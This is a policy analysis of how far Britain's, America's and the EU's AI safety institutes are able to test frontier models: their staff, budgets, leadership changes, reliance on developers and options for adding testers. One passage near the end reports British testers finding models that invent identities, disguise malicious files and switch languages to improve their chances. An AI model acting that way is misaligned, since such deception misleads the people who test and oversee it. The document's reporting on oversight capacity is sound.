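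The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, which also lists priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives that office's 2025 headcount. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the institute's headcount at only about 100 in May 2026, probably because it includes only technical staff.

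Counts of staff in the EU's safety unit vary by source and month, but all are close to 40. A Commission official told Soares that the unit had 38 staff and the compliance team had 34. In June, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cited a parliamentary reply saying that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

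The numbers of tests are not comparable. NIST counts evaluations, and one model can have several, while the British institute counts models. Both counts include models already on the market.

CAISSI's entire appropriation would cover the salaries of about 51 people at UK AISI's top rate for staff below senior level, £145,000 (about $195,000), with nothing left for pensions, offices or tests. Tests can also be expensive. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network cost $168. Running 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length would cost $840,000, more than 8 percent of CAISSI's appropriation, to test one model in one risk area. A developer may supply the computing free, but the size of the government's test then depends on how much the company provides.

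Acting on a warning takes far more money than producing one. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators want about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027. More than $60 million of that would go to filling critical positions, six times what CAISI gets in a year. The appropriators also want a cybersecurity adviser for every state, who could pass a finding about a new model to a water company, for example.

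The EU's AI Office can demand access but has only a few dozen people in its safety unit. UK AISI has the largest testing staff of the three but cannot demand anything. If the EU wants to test models before launch, it first needs more staff. More money alone would not have got UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

### Changes at the top

The American institute had three heads in about four months of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, held the technical meetings with Anthropic during the June recall and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. The Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who runs the institute's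 parent body, then became acting director. By November the institute still had no permanent head.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would still work on AI, but losing three experienced people would noticeably reduce the capacity of an office as small as CAISSI. The move also raises questions about CAISSI's independence.

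Turnover at CAISI seems to have hurt its influence more than its technical work. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as before. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models, and many in Washington regard its technical staff as among the city's best. But a director who has been in post for a few weeks has little influence with a cabinet secretary, and when Fall left, the office lost the person who had dealt with Anthropic in its most serious dispute. Still, CAISI had little say in that dispute even while he was there, so steady leadership might not have changed the outcome.

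The EU's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked in telecoms policy and research funding, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The vacancy did not stop the unit from helping to produce the Code of Practice.

The British institute has also changed directors, from Adam Beaumont, its interim director, to Henry de Zoete. But in May 2026 its chair, Ian Hogarth, had been there since June 2023 and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, since October 2023, so they could remember what each company had agreed to and why.

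### Proposals to fund the American institute

Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law (H.R. 9363) would authorise $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed. The money would still need a separate spending bill. Obernolte thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The Great American AI Act, a draft he and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would also authorise $100 million.

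The idea has support in both parties. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the amendment, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at a July hearing reported by FedScoop that CAISI could benefit from more resources. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked Congress for more funding for CAISI. It may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a friendly institute without powers to a regulator that has them.

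Even at $100 million a year, the United States might spend less than Britain, though it has most of the leading developers and Britain has none. Britain's science department (DSIT) has allocated £240 million to UK AISI for the four years to 2029–30, according to its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If it spreads the new money over the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million ($120 million) a year.

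### Learning from results and having people to read them

Supporters of sharing say that officials build capacity by reading results and running tests. Sceptics say that governments need capacity before sharing is useful, because a report has no effect if nobody there can understand it. There is evidence for both views.

In June 2023, the British department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a model before its release. By its first anniversary, it had evaluated 16 models and could run several testing exercises at once, according to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

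The tests also produced tools that remain when staff leave. The institute's engineers wrote Inspect, software for running evaluations, and published it for anyone to use. They later added InspectSandbox, InspectCyber and ControlArena. Governments, companies and academics now use these tools, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The institute's staff also developed statistical methods for judging how reliable an evaluator is, and ways of analysing full transcripts.

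Transcript analysis matters more as models become agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked will record a success and miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way.

This is good evidence that testing builds skill, but weaker evidence for sharing results before release. The British institute had money and recruits from the start, and in April 2024 it practised on models already on sale. Early access offers things a public model cannot, such as versions without refusals and weeks of attacking and repairing the model alongside the developer's engineers. Testers also learn sooner which of their tests have become too easy.

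In the United States, CAISI had expertise and tested well, but officials had no duty to consult it and made little use of it. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took the model off the market in June, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

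Staffing and budget limits have hampered the EU's enforcement of the AI Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office's first requests for information show that a small team with legal power can question more than 30 companies at once, since a letter takes little work to send. Reading the replies takes longer. Mondaq notes that an inadequate reply can lead to evaluations, and running those would soon exhaust a unit of about 40 people.

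There is no clear public case of an AI developer's report going unread for lack of staff, though governments may keep such cases private. Finance has a well-documented case of a regulator failing to follow up properly on reports it received. Between 1992 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business, one of which listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC, which had some 3,500 employees by the end of that period, looked into Madoff several times. Its inspector general found in 2009 that inexperienced staff had never properly checked with outside parties whether his trades had taken place. The trades were fictitious, and investors lost billions. The SEC had plenty of staff, but they did not know which question to ask next. An official who reads "10 of 40 tasks solved"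 can fail in the same way.

A government can start asking for evaluation results before it has full regulatory capacity, as long as it first builds a small competent group. The British group had about 30 people when it was already testing unreleased models, and most rich countries could build one that size. Waiting for full capacity would mean losing what the government could learn from the results in the meantime. Without such a group, a government that collects reports learns little and may wrongly believe that someone is overseeing the models.

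The EU AI Office's safety and compliance units had 72 staff in July 2026, far fewer than estimates of what full capacity requires. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a figure of more than 150 people for overseeing the most powerful models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200 between them. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office as a whole, subject to the 2027 budget. In the meantime, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI sensibly recommends concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

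### Dependence on the companies

Officials who learn about AI from the companies that make it may come to depend on those companies or adopt their view of the technology. Britain has some reason to worry about this. The New York Times reports that researchers at the country's institute do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. They therefore cannot easily check what a company tells them about its training data.

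Access is also not guaranteed to last. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

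Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a British biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could be worth twice what the government is spending on the new laboratory at the programme's centre. They don't go to the AI Security Institute, but a minister who restricted one of those models would also be taking a tool away from British scientists.

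Rules on jobs and shareholdings are one way to limit conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion towards $900 billion, so showing good faith cost him a large gain. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and limits how they may lobby their agency after they leave.

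A senior American bank examiner must wait a year after leaving before taking a job with a bank he supervised, and the agency that oversees national banks generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. An AI institute could rotate its testers between developers in the same way. Rotation would lose some expertise, since a tester who had spent a year learning how one company's filters work would have to start again at the next one. It would also make it easier for one company's secrets to reach another.

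A stricter approach would be to avoid hiring from the companies at all, and the removal of Burns shows the consequences of doing so. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned how at a developer or by working closely with one. Leung came from OpenAI, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A government can best answer the charge that it has adopted the companies' view of their models by running its own tests. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that in the summer of 2026 British testers found models inventing identities, disguising malicious files and switching languages to improve their chances, none of which the developers had anticipated. An institute that shared the companies' view would have been very unlikely to publish those findings. The institute's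 own experiments also contradicted the impression OpenAI had given of GPT-6 Astra.

Governments can also draw on several other sources of information. Testers can study open-weight models without anyone's permission, outside evaluators such as METR see different records, and intelligence agencies know what hostile states are trying to do. A developer would find it hard to mislead all of them in the same direction.

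A government with skilled staff and excellent tests can still fail to get access to the next model unless it has a legal right to test it. A country without developers of its own may find that right hard to enforce against companies whose home government objects.

### Ways to get capacity quickly

Higher pay is the obvious first step in helping the EU AI Office hire technical staff. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax, while top AI companies pay technical staff seven figures. The UK AI Security Institute cannot match that either, yet many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, which suggests that pay explains only part of Europe's difficulty in hiring.

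Hiring at the AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office's staff must be EU citizens, and it faces pressure to balance nationalities, whereas the British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. Recruiting faster and from a wider pool would cost less than competing on salary.

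Kratsios wants experts to come into government for "tours of duty". The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets US agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits, usually for up to two years. If a borrowed tester needs six months to become fully useful, a two-year tour provides 18 months of full productivity, and the tester then leaves with the knowledge they gained. Overlapping tours and thorough records reduce the loss of knowledge, but a permanent employee has to keep the records.

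The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres to assess AI models. Universities and non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts, and the government already pays for their experts. The federation names four centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department would designate them for this work, and federal officials with security clearances would make the final decision.

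The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, they work with the agencies concerned, and their contracts restrict outside work. Using them is probably the fastest way to add testers who can handle classified material. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews.

The federation concedes that an extra assessor adds time and expense. When the review lasts at most 30 days, time that officials spend reading a centre's assessment leaves less for testing. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them, and FedRAMP authorisations have often taken a year or more. The centres would also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else. Some of the knowledge would build up in the centres,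 so the agencies would still need people able to disagree with an assessment.

Accredited private testers could add more people, conflicts of interest aside, but the government would have to accredit them and employ supervisors with much the same skills as testers. Under the draft Great American AI Act, large developers would have to engage a licensed verification organisation within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. CAISI would license and oversee these organisations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, CAISI's director could also order extra audits, and developers would report serious incidents to the centre, within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. With $10 million a year, CAISI could not do all this and keep testing models.

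Countries can also divide the work. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to make their testing compatible, and Britain's partnership with Canada provided for staff to move between the two institutes. One country could concentrate on biology and another on hacking, and each would save the cost of a second team. But a partner might withhold a result, or the developer's government might delay access to a model, just when a country needs it and no longer has its own specialists. Shared software such as Inspect does not carry that risk, because any government can download it, adapt it and run it on its own computers, even if it loses access to the next model.
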